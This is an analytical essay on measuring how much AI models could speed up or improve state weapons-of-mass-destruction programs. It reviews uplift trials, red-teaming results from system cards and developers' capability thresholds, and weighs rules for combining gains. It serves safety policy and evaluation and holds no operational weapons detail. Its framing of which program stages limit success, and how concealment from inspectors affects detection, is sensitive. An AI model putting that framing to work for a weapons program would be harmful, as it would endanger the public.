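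Inspectors have limited time to cover many sites. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, or fewer than 16 per state on average, and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. A memo published by the Stanton Foundation describes a tool in which larger or more frequent inspections raise the chance of detection but must fit within a budget. AI that helped inspectors choose where to look could raise the detection rate without a larger budget.

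Work on such tools is under way. Allison and Herzog describe automated image analysis, pattern recognition in trade records, and machine learning that helps distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests. *Proliferation Monitoring with Hidden Markov Models* (Hollis, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses a method that infers an unseen condition from the signals it produces. Green Savers' *Inteligência artificial poderá ajudar inspetores da ONU a detetar enriquecimento de urânio* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Sharjah have developed an AI system that could strengthen the monitoring of nuclear material.

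Faster alarms raise the detection rate less than proportionally, because people still have to investigate them. The model that Jankovsky and colleagues used includes both the time to notice an anomaly and the time to rule out a false alarm. If each averages 20 months, detection takes 40 months on average, a rate of 2.5% a month. If AI halved the time to notice, the rate would rise to 3.3%. Even instant alarms could raise it only to 5%, because Amdahl's law limits speedups in detection as well as in the program.

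Confirmation can be slow. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it had still not finished evaluating possible undeclared activities for 60 of the 132 states with both safeguards agreements and Additional Protocols in force. If AI produced more alerts than inspectors could check, the backlog might grow and the detection rate might fall. Tools that helped inspectors dismiss false alarms could therefore raise the detection rate more than tools that generated new leads.

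## What has been measured, stage by stage

To use any of these models, an analyst has to know how much AI changes the time, cost, output, visibility or chance of success at each stage. No published trial has measured this for a state program. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people plan or carry out part of a task with and without AI, and from the tests developers run before releasing a model. Most participants have been novices, and most tasks have been desk work.

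### Early scores for whole plans

In 2023 Soice and colleagues asked three groups of students with no scientific training to question chatbots about biological threats. The chatbots gave them relevant information, but no group worked without AI, so the exercise could not measure uplift.

In 2024, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams (45 people) to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model. Experts scored the plans, and the teams with AI did not score significantly higher. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 64% of the time.

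A trial of this size can detect only a large effect. If the standard deviation of team scores is half the average score, a trial would need about 98 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement, and about 390 for a 10% improvement. A score for the whole plan also cannot show which parts improved. AI could have improved one part of the plans and worsened another, leaving the total unchanged.

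Peppin and colleagues reviewed four such studies at the end of 2024, including OpenAI's trial with 100 people. They concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access alone. They also found that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in all three studies that included an internet-only comparison, so the agreement between those studies is weaker evidence than it looks. The trials established that AI in 2023 and early 2024 had no large effect on the plans written by novices and experts. The trials were too small to rule out the modest gains that matter in a model with many stages.

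### Larger effects, mostly at a desk

Later trials found more uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares the human studies published so far (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In a 2025 trial by Anthropic with eight to ten people per group, the uplift ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. In 2026 Arora and colleagues gave 57 novices biology tasks to do on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it.

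Laboratory trials have found much less uplift. Anthropic saw no evidence of it in a 2025 trial of eight people. Results from a pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, with five people in each group, favoured AI, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive. The largest trial, by Hong and colleagues, randomly assigned 153 novices. AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, although it brought a modest benefit at intermediate steps.

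The trial gives little reason to prefer a weakest-link model over a multiplicative one, because both predict much the same as that last result, in which people improved along the way but not at the end. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task has five steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and that AI multiplies each chance by 1.1. The chance of completing all five rises from 3.1% to 5.0%. With about 76 people in each group, two or three would finish without AI and about four with it, too small a difference for any statistical test to distinguish from chance.

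The choice of score can also favour one model of how speedups combine before anyone analyses the data. *Section 2*, an online extract from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial on planning in virology. (A system card is a developer's report of its tests on a new model.) The control group averaged 0.27 out of 1, and the best group, which used Mythos Preview as an agent, averaged 0.68. Participants assisted by Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

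A fractional score gives credit for each part done well, so it treats the plan additively. By that measure, the best group did 2.5 times as well as the control group. But a single critical failure may be enough to ruin a plan. If failures occur independently at random, the share of plans with none is exp(−6.6), or 0.14%, with Opus 4.6 and exp(−4.3), or 1.4%, with Mythos Preview. Cutting the failures by a third makes a sound plan ten times as likely, but still very unlikely.

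The ratio of 2.5 is almost the same as the 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. This doesn't show that AI had stopped improving, because the trials may have differed in their tasks and scoring. Scores also cannot exceed 1, so with a control group at 0.27, no tool could produce a ratio above 3.7.

These results count against part of the sceptical case, because AI now helps novices with information and planning more than the early trials could find. Peppin and colleagues also argued that nobody had connected better information to success at later, physical steps, and that point has held up better. Hong and colleagues tested something close to that connection and found at most a modest effect, though they used AI models from mid-2025.

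### Creating plans and improving them

Gupta and colleagues also ran a much larger trial of their own. Amazon's AI safety staff and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited people with some relevant education but little expertise, and 527 of them produced plans in one of the four CBRN domains. Some had a pre-release AI model and others had ordinary web search. The plans went to 67 experts, who did not know which participants had used AI.

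The trial had three groups. One planned with web search and then stopped, and another planned with AI from the start. The crossover group planned with web search on the first day and revised the same plans with AI on the second. Gupta and colleagues measured what they call generative uplift, the help AI gives in creating a plan, by comparing new plans written with and without AI. They measured revisionist uplift, the help AI gives in improving a plan, by comparing the crossover group's revised plans with its original ones.

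Technical experts judged the science at each step, and operational experts judged the practical work, including the chance that security forces would stop the plot. A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared in both created and revised plans.

Only the radiological domain passed, with the clearest gains in the technical quality of newly created plans. In the chemical domain, AI brought no technical gain, but it helped participants improve the operational side of existing plans. There was no material uplift in the biological or nuclear domain. In at least one domain, AI significantly changed created plans in one direction and revised plans in the other. (Amazon later added safeguards, and on retesting the model no longer exceeded the limits.)

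A single combined score would have hidden most of these differences. In the radiological domain, technical experts gave plans created with AI a 28% average chance of achieving delivery and revised plans 17%. Operational experts reversed the order, giving created plans 21% and revised plans 28%. Averaged over both kinds of plan, the panels' ratings were 23% and 25%, which looks like agreement. These are ratings of AI-assisted plans, not gains over a baseline, but averaged gains can mislead in the same way.

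A state program's specialists already have plans, so help with improving plans is more relevant to them than help with starting from nothing. But the trial's result for revising plans is less certain than its result for starting from nothing. The crossover group had four more hours to work on its plans on the second day, and no group spent a second day revising without AI. Some of the improvement attributed to AI may therefore have come from the extra time.

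The quality of the model's instructions was a poor guide to uplift. Experts rated the instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans, the highest share of any domain, compared with 19% of the biological plans. Yet AI produced no technical gain in the chemical domain. Measuring uplift therefore requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not, rather than only testing the model's answers.

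Gupta and colleagues told the experts to rate each step as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, and then to rate the whole plan. The step ratings are therefore the conditional probabilities that a multiplicative model needs under the chain rule. An analyst with the full data could multiply the step ratings and compare the product with the overall rating. If the overall rating was closer to the lowest step rating than to the product, the experts would be thinking in terms of a weakest link. This would test how experts reason about plans, not how real programs behave.

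The rule for material uplift could miss small gains spread over many steps. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with a rated 50% chance of success, and AI raises each chance to 59%. No step improves by the required ten percentage points. The chance of completing all five more than doubles, from 3.1% to 7.1%, but this is a rise of only four points, so it doesn't count either. The rule makes sense for avoiding false alarms in a trial that compares dozens of ratings, but it is poorly suited to studying how small gains combine.

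The trial also excluded experts. Gupta and colleagues argue that experts would inflate the measured effect, because their existing skill would be mistaken for help from AI. This would be a problem without a control group, but random assignment puts equally skilled people in both groups, so the comparison removes the effect of existing skill. Their better reason is that most developers' safety policies are about actors whom AI newly enables, not about how much faster a capable organisation could work.

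### Time saved by experts

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists act as attackers to find out what a model can contribute, comes closer to a state program. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked its experts to rate uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, defined partly as a level that "saves expert meaningful time". Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

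A rating of 2 cannot be used in a schedule because nobody defined how much time is "meaningful". The spread among the chemists is another reason for caution, since with three raters, replacing one could change the conclusion. In an independent review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that most of Anthropic's risk assessment rests on weaknesses observed in exercises of this kind.

The same system card describes a 16-hour exercise on a beneficial problem, protecting crops from a hypothetical disease. Five biologists with doctorates worked with people experienced in using language models. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure.

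Every team had AI, so the exercise did not measure uplift. It is more relevant to a program that has experts at some stages and near-novices at others. If generalists with AI can nearly match specialists with AI, a state could more easily cover gaps in its staff. Five teams are weak evidence for that, and their work ended with a written plan.

Expertise also helped users catch the model's mistakes. Anthropic reports that the model gave over-optimistic plans, made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and overlooked how errors compound across a program with many steps. Users who knew enough to challenge it tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward. An expert team may therefore gain more from the same tool than its higher starting point would suggest. The model's trouble with compounding errors also suggests that AI is less useful for fitting stages together than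 for work within one stage. These findings call for some caution because the red-teamers mostly used a version of the model without the usual safety training, and Anthropic suspects that this version's faults were more pronounced.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's results in this area differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. Unlike the earlier ratings, the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, produced an estimate in days. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Teams had 16 hours to work on one of two problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

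Sixteen hours is two working days, so the estimate implies that the teams worked about 7.5 times as fast with AI. However, nobody timed a team without AI, and the graders estimated only how long it would take to reproduce the teams' reports, none of which scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The 13 days saved are worth less to a program if the resulting report would not work in practice.

Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio would be infinite for those participants, but only because of the deadline. A program with three weeks to spare would save a finite amount of time.

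Even if the 7.5-fold speedup is right, it applies only to work like the exercise, so Amdahl's law limits the total time saved. If such work makes up a tenth of the example program's 60 months, the speedup would save 5.2 months. If it makes up a third, the speedup would save about 17 months. None of these exercises measures that share.

Tests like this might also miss a sudden improvement. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the higher of the company's two biological thresholds, but doubts that the method would show in advance when someone will learn to work around the models' weaknesses. A team with years to learn a tool might get much more from it than participants who had 16 hours.

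### Which model the evidence supports

For most quantities that matter to a state program, the closest measurement covers a different kind of actor or only part of the work.

| Quantity | Closest measurement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Graders' estimate of 15 working days for 16 hours of work with Mythos 5.2 | Nobody timed a group without AI, and the work was all planning |
| Chance of success | Experts' ratings of each step and whole plan, by Gupta and colleagues | Novices wrote the plans, and nobody carried them out |
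| Concealment | Experts' ratings of the chance that security forces would intervene, by Gupta and colleagues | Refers to individual plotters, not a program under inspection for years |
| Cost | None in these studies | |
| Scale | None in these studies | |

On a computational design problem, Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 human candidates. The model worked alone with a two-hour limit on its use of tools, while the humans had two to three hours for the task. The result hints at an advantage of scale, because a weapons program could run many such attempts at once but can hire only so many leading specialists. However, the result applies to one digital task, and more designs help only if the program can test them.

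An additive model of time is the best supported, mainly because it requires little experimental data. An analyst can get a usable range from a rough speedup for desk work and the program's schedule, as long as the range reflects uncertainty about how much of the program is desk work.

The trials do not supply the inputs that the multiplicative model needs for a state, because the ratios of 2.53 and 4.16 are for novices' scores. Applying either ratio at each of five stages would multiply the total chance by more than 100, which is impossible for a program whose chance starts at 0.121. Even for novices, the trials cover too few stages to show whether similar gains would occur at every stage.

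The contrast between computer tasks and laboratory work fits the loose version of the weakest-link model, in which a hard stage limits the result most. The data do not support the strict version for the chance of success, because no trial has helped people only at the easier stages, followed them to the end of a long project, and found that their final results did not improve.

### A trial that could tell the models apart

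Researchers could run that trial on something harmless. Suppose teams of engineers have six months to design, build, calibrate and install river-level sensors, and calibration is the hardest stage. The researchers would randomly assign each team to one of four conditions: no AI, AI at the easier stages only, AI at calibration only, or AI throughout. Comparing the gain from using AI throughout with the gains from the two partial conditions would show how the separate gains combine.

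The table gives invented results for the share of teams that finish with working sensors.

| Model | No AI | AI at easier stages | AI at hardest stage | AI at all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Multiplicative | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Strict weakest link | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The strict weakest-link model would be the easiest to reject. It predicts no gain from AI at the easier stages, where the other two predict a gain of ten percentage points, and a trial with about 290 teams per condition would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. Telling 50% from 60% in the last column would take about 670 teams per condition, or nearly 2,700 in total, because that comparison includes random error from all four conditions. If the gains were smaller, the models' predictions would be closer together and the trial would need even more teams.

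Recruiting 2,700 engineering teams for six months is impractical, so the trial would have to collect more data from each team. The best way is to record every stage separately. When a team failed at a stage, the organisers could give it a working version of that stage so it could attempt the next. Every team would then provide evidence about every stage. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% at one stage would take about 90 teams with help at that stage and 90 without.

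This arrangement would also measure dependence between stages. If teams that needed a rescue at the design stage did worse at calibration than the other teams, success at the two stages would be linked. The organisers could also check for a common cause by recording whether the same mistaken AI advice had harmed work at more than one stage.

Measuring time and cost would take fewer teams than measuring success rates, since each team provides a number of days and a sum spent instead of a pass or fail. If the stages ran strictly in sequence, the days saved with AI throughout should equal the sum of the days saved in the two partial conditions. A larger joint saving would suggest that parallel work had been hiding some of the gains. The trial could also let half the teams move staff and money between stages. If help at the easier stages shortened calibration for those teams alone, that would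 show a program using savings at one stage to speed up another.

The teams should be experienced and have several weeks to learn the tools before the trial begins. Otherwise the trial would again measure beginners, either at the work or at using AI. The size of the gains would not carry over from river sensors to a weapons program, where the tasks, the staff and the share of physical work are all different. How the gains combine is more likely to carry over, because that depends on which stages must all succeed, which can run side by side, and whether managers can move resources between them.

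## Turning several gains into one capability threshold

A developer that has estimated how much an AI model could help a weapons program still has to decide whether to strengthen its safeguards. Many developers make this decision with a capability threshold, a level of AI capability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR in which nine of 12 published safety policies had such thresholds. A model either crosses a threshold or does not, so the developer has to combine several different kinds of gains into a single yes-or-no judgment.

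### The threshold for state programs

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) introduced a threshold that a model would cross if it could "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" that had relevant expert teams. The model could do this, for example, by designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatically reducing technical barriers.

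The policy introduced its examples with "such as" and joined them with "or", so the list was open and one form of help could be enough. But the overall uplift had to be substantial. A large speedup alone could qualify, and the wording did not rule out several smaller gains that were substantial together, though the policy gave no method for combining them.

An appendix defined the threshold more narrowly. AI would have to enable a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This is a single test of what a team can do, not of how long the work takes or what it costs. Cutting the example program from 60 months to 48 might count as acceleration under the main text, but would not by itself pass the appendix's test. The test also covered only biology and started from a junior team, although the threshold was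 meant for programs that already had experts.

This policy required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach it. Two months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the wording about states.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) changed the wording. It has a threshold for AI that can "significantly help threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The threshold no longer mentions state programs, nuclear or radiological weapons, or the three forms of help.

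Anthropic soon found the new wording too broad. Anterola and colleagues report that the company wrote in April 2026 that "many models already" gave significant help if the threshold was read literally, and that this reading did not match the risks Anthropic had in mind. The company revised the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, contains the revised wording. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons of this kind. With the model, a well-resourced team could complete the whole process from design to deployment, which would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of such a team is a program with millions of dollars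 and support from recent PhDs. The threshold also requires less damage than it did in February, and harm comparable to that of COVID-19 is now enough.

This wording fits a state that lacks a leading specialist, but the threshold would not count the years of work the same model could save a state that already employs one.

Another threshold in Version 3.4 covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. At that point, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their models will not significantly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by anyone, even users with the support of a leading state. This threshold is the closest successor to the 2025 wording about acceleration, but Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research under it, so a large speedup in weapons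 work alone would not trigger it.

Version 3 also weakened the link between thresholds and safeguards. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. For novel weapons, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers. The industry recommendation is stricter and includes security strong enough to stop well-resourced and well-staffed attackers.

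### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), in the wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce, sets two alternative conditions for a "Critical" level of biological and chemical capability. The model can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. The threshold does not mention states, though the expert could work for one. Faster or cheaper work on a known weapon would not count.

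OpenAI has applied a Critical level only in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet that level. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on September 1, making Astra the first OpenAI model at this level. The biological Critical level remained largely untested, and as of July, Anterola and colleagues had found no published evaluation that turned it into a specific test. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes risk tiers for CBRN.

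A model reaches Google DeepMind's "CBRN uplift level 1" threshold if the uplift it gives "low to medium resourced actors" in reference scenarios results in additional expected harm at severe scale. Some poorer states might count as such actors, but a well-funded program would not. The wording dates from September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to focus on the most critical threats. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

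| Threshold | Actor | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state program with experts | Substantially uplift the program, for example by accelerating it |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams | Significantly help with weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Well-resourced team with recent PhDs | Replace the scarce expertise that is the primary barrier |
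| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enable a novel threat, or complete the full cycle unaided |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | Add expected harm at severe scale |

Only the first row names state programs or mentions the speed of existing work. If the example program were developing a known weapon and AI gave it the broad gains, it is hard to see how those gains would count toward any of the later thresholds.

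### A common floor

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues respond to these differences by proposing a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. They argue that when thresholds are hard to compare or audit, a company can adopt a weak one while claiming to match its competitors, which puts pressure on the others to follow. Under their proposal, any company could still set a stricter threshold.

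For deliberate misuse, the paper starts from expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The analyst calculates this with and without AI for each route to harm and adds up the differences. Another factor represents how widely the developer releases the model. It equals 1 for public access through the developer's own service, is lower for restricted access, and can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model. For a single state program that makes one attempt, AI would mostly affect the chance of success.

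The method works best for cyberattacks, because researchers can run a whole simulated attack and count how often a model completes it. Anterola and colleagues propose that enhanced safeguards should begin once a model's completion rate, measured with a fixed computing budget and number of tries, is distinguishable from zero. Their test is whether the lower end of an exact confidence interval is above zero. This is true whenever the model succeeds at least once, so a single success would be enough to trigger the safeguards.

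Two models released in April 2026 illustrate the need for a common floor. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten tries, and OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten tries but triggered no threshold, because Anthropic's policy had none for cyberattacks. The proposed floor would have required enhanced safeguards for both models.

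The biological part of the paper divides an attack into six stages. Its basic formula multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage, with OR gates at the two stages where an attacker could choose between substitute routes. This part also sorts actors into four levels, from novices to state programs. Anterola and colleagues conclude that state programs fall outside the scope of both OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's upper threshold, and they find no equivalent threshold at Google DeepMind.

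That reading is reasonable, although neither company's wording excludes states. A model capable enough to cross either threshold would probably help a state too, but a model could also help a state a great deal without crossing either one. The paper also quotes Anthropic's April 2026 wording, which the company had replaced by the time the paper appeared in July.

The proposed biological floor has two conditions:

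- Simulations based on experts' estimates for each stage show that AI raises the chance of success by more than a preset ratio, such as 2, at the 90th percentile. Roughly one simulation in ten would have to exceed the ratio.
- The uplift is concentrated at the binding stages, which are the three that depend mostly on physical work or tacit knowledge.

Anterola and colleagues add the second condition because AI already scores very well on tests of the stages that depend more on information. Without it, they argue, gains that leave the chance of success unchanged could trigger the floor.

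But gains that leave the chance of success unchanged would already fail the first condition. If the estimates are right, the second condition matters only when AI has doubled the chance of success mainly through the other stages, in which case it stops a real increase from triggering the floor. A better defence of the second condition is that experts who see near-perfect test scores might overestimate how much AI helps in practice at those stages. The condition would still be too strict for one of the stages it excludes, because the paper reports elsewhere that tests of design work at that stage have not reached their ceiling.

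Anterola and colleagues expect AI to eventually help with the binding stages, because design tools, laboratory automation and automated DNA synthesis could turn physical problems into informational ones. One system they cite plans gene-editing experiments for researchers without that expertise. Another took a project from computer design to laboratory testing and produced 92 experimentally validated nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, against the virus that causes COVID-19. In a survey based on 130 expert interviews, about 76% of the experts were concerned about misuse of AI in biology. Their concern is weaker evidence than the working systems, and even those were beneficial research projects with professional support. Still, the systems make it risky for a policy to rely on the same list of binding stages for years.

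The floor cannot be used yet, and Anterola and colleagues call the proposal "a target specification rather than a live floor". It needs estimates of AI's effect at each binding stage, which they acknowledge do not exist. No biological test combines coverage of the whole chain, room for AI models to improve and validation outside the company that uses it. Successful sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check the model behind the floor against real outcomes.

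Even with that data, the floor would not cover states. It applies to the lower thresholds, which concern novices, and Anterola and colleagues say the upper thresholds need a separate, higher trigger. They also say that the type of actor probably affects how much stages depend on one another and how easily one route can substitute for another. A floor for states would need its own estimates of both.

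### Five rules for combining gains

Suppose a developer wanted a new threshold for state programs. It could combine the gains in at least five ways:

- **Any gain:** at least one measured gain exceeds a bar.
- **All gains:** every measured gain exceeds the bar.
- **Weighted sum:** the gains, multiplied by weights and added, exceed a bar.
- **Outcome:** a model of the whole program predicts a large enough change in its result.
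- **Binding stage:** AI brings a large enough gain at the stage that limits the program most.

The next table applies these rules to the example program, using invented thresholds. It covers the broad gains, the gains outside stage C, and a tool whose only effect is to halve the time for stage A. The outcome is the chance that the program both succeeds technically and avoids detection.

| Rule and bar | Broad gains | Gains outside C | Stage A in half the time |
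|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain above 25% | No (largest is 20%) | No (largest is 20%) | Yes (50%) |
| All gains above 25% | No | No | No |
| Weighted sum above 15% | Yes (17.5%) | No (12.5%) | No (1.25%) |
| Joint chance at least 1.5 times the baseline | Yes (2.0 times) | Yes (1.75 times) | No (1.03 times) |
| Gain of at least 10% at C | Yes (20%) | No (none) | No (none) |

The weighted sum gives a weight of one quarter to each of four gains: the cuts in the program's time, cost and detection rate, and the average rise in the stages' chances of success. The binding-stage rule counts stage C's time, cost and chance of success, but leaves out the detection rate because it applies to the whole program.

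### A bar for each gain

The any-gain rule has the worst results in the table. It triggers for the tool that raises the joint chance by 3%, but not for the gains that raise it by 75% or 100%. Because the rule evaluates each gain separately, it can miss compounding and can trigger on a gain that hardly matters.

Defenders of this rule can answer that it needs no model of a secret program. It is the easiest rule to audit because an outside laboratory could repeat each measurement and check it against the bar. A developer worried about compounding could lower the bar to 15%, and both sets of gains would then trigger the rule. But so would a tool that cut a fifth of the time from one short stage, as many ordinary software tools might.

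More measurements also mean more false alarms. If a developer ran 20 independent tests and each had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold by luck, at least one would do so 64% of the time. An auditor would have to check that the developer had chosen its tests in advance and corrected for the number of tests.

A policy would have to specify the threshold's unit as well as its number, because a 20% cut in time is the same as a 25% increase in speed. If the threshold were 25% or more, the broad gains would meet it when the developer reported speed but not when it reported time.

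The all-gains rule applies strict weakest-link logic to the gains themselves, because the smallest gain decides the result. The rule can therefore miss a large increase in the program's chance of success. If AI made success at stage C certain but changed nothing else, the program's joint chance of success would more than triple, but the rule would not be triggered. Neither set of gains includes an improvement in scale, so if the rule covered scale, neither set would trigger it at any bar above zero.

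This strictness is also an argument for the rule. If a model improved every quantity by a quarter, few people would dispute that it had crossed a meaningful threshold, so a developer could attach very costly safeguards to the rule without much fear of a false alarm. But a developer could avoid the threshold by not testing one quantity, so an auditor would have to check closely for missing measurements. The published trials don't measure cost or scale for weapons work, so no model could trigger a rule that required both today.

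### Adding gains with weights

A weighted sum assumes that a gain in one quantity can make up for a lack of gain in another, at a fixed rate. It captures several modest gains better than a separate bar for each, but whether the total crosses the threshold can depend on the weights. With equal weights, the gains outside C score 12.5%, below the threshold of 15%. If the developer gave 70% of the weight to concealment and 10% to each of the others, the same gains would score 17% and cross it.

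The choice of inputs can matter just as much. The broad gains raise the chance of success by 10% at each stage but by 61% for the whole program. If the developer entered 61% instead of 10%, the equally weighted score would rise from 17.5% to 30%. The 61% already includes the compounding across stages, so the score would reflect it even though the rule only adds.

Defenders of weighted sums argue that every rule involves judgements about what matters, and that publishing the weights at least lets others see and challenge those judgements. An auditor could recalculate the score in minutes and test how far the weights could move before the answer changed. But the auditor could not show that the weights were correct, because no experiment can establish how many months of delay are worth one percentage point of detection risk. The Generation IV forum declined to merge its measures for a similar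 reason.

One form of weighted sum avoids this problem. Adding the logarithms of ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so

log of the joint ratio = sum of the logs of the stages' success ratios + fall in exposure

For the broad gains, using natural logarithms, this is 0.477 + 0.216, or 0.693, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.0. The formula sets the weights, so no one has to choose them. It omits cost because cost affects the joint chance only if the program spends the savings on something else. This version is an outcome rule written as a sum, and it depends on the same model of the program.

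### Modelling the outcome

The outcome rule is the only one of the five that fires for both sets of gains but not for the faster stage A. This is partly because the test scores the rules by the joint chance, which this rule uses directly. In a real assessment, the developer would know neither the program's structure nor the true size of the gains.

The rule depends on the model's assumptions. The example assumes that the stages' chances of success multiply and that the detection rate is constant. If the true gain in success at each stage were 5% instead of 10%, the ratio for the broad gains would be 1.58, still above the 1.5 threshold, but the ratio for the gains outside C would fall to 1.45, below it. Slightly overestimating the gains at several stages could therefore cause a false alarm, and slightly underestimating them could hide a real increase.

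The gains outside C pass the bar at any initial detection rate above about 0.14% a month, so the result is not very sensitive to that rate. The gains would fall short for a state that built its weapon openly, because concealment would then have no value and the ratio would be 1.46.

If the bar is very close to the estimate, the decision can depend on rounding. Anterola and colleagues suggest a ratio of 2 as an example. With that bar, the broad gains would narrowly fail under the continuous formula for detection, which gives 1.999, but pass if the monthly chances of escaping detection are multiplied instead, which gives 2.002. Real measurements are much less precise. In one of Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4.5 had an uplift ratio of 1.97 against a preset level of 2, and Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic gave no confidence interval. It is more sensible to require a stated probability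 that the ratio exceeds the bar, as Anterola and colleagues' floor does, than to compare a single estimate with the bar.

The developer must also decide whether to set the threshold as a ratio or in percentage points. If the detection rate started at 5% a month, the broad gains would easily pass a threshold ratio of 1.5 but miss a threshold of five percentage points, because the joint chance would start so low. Percentage points are closer to the harm that a threshold is meant to prevent, but they require an estimate of the program's baseline chance of success, which is usually much less certain than the ratio.

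Anthropic already uses an outcome rule for AI research. One way to cross that threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double for reasons that plausibly include automation. The company has revised the definition twice since February 2026 and writes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One difficulty was how to treat cases where AI only offset a slowdown from other causes, so that progress stayed on trend. Anthropic decided not to count them. A weapons threshold probably should count such cases. If AI prevented a one-year delay in a struggling program, the uplift would be a full year, even though the schedule would show no change.

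The outcome rule takes the most work to audit. An auditor would need the model for combining the gains, the estimates for every stage and the reasons behind them. The auditor could then rerun the calculation with different assumptions. In cybersecurity, the auditor could also test an AI model on a whole simulated attack. Nobody can do that for a state weapons program, and some of the best information about such programs is classified. A developer might also adjust a few uncertain inputs until the result fell below the threshold.

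Supporters reply that every other rule also relies on a model of the outcome, but an unstated one. A 25% bar on each gain allows four gains of 20%, whether or not anyone has calculated their combined effect. This is a strong reason to do the calculation but a weaker reason to rely on the result alone, because a stated model can still be wrong.

### Watching the binding stage

A binding-stage rule assumes that gains elsewhere matter little until the hardest stage improves. In the example, it does not count the gains outside stage C, even though they raise the joint chance of success by 75%. The rule can also be too easy to satisfy. If AI raised the chance of success at stage C from 0.30 to 0.33 and changed nothing else, that gain would meet the 10% bar, but the joint chance would rise only from 0.066 to 0.073.

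Watching only stage C, the hardest stage, makes sense when that stage is nearly impossible, as it may be for a novice. Gains at other stages then add almost nothing, in percentage points, to the overall chance of success. This may no longer hold for a state that has hired experts and built facilities.

Supporters can also argue that the rule directs scarce testing effort to where it is most informative. AI models already do well on many tests of written knowledge, so evaluators would learn little from another high score there, while a first clear gain at a physical stage would be new information. An auditor would also have only one stage to examine, which is much less work than checking a model of the whole program.

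However, the auditor would first have to agree with the developer on which stage binds, and the developer has an incentive to choose one where its model performs badly. The right choice also varies between states and over time. To keep the rule current, a policy could require an outside group to name the binding stage, explain its choice and review it every few months.

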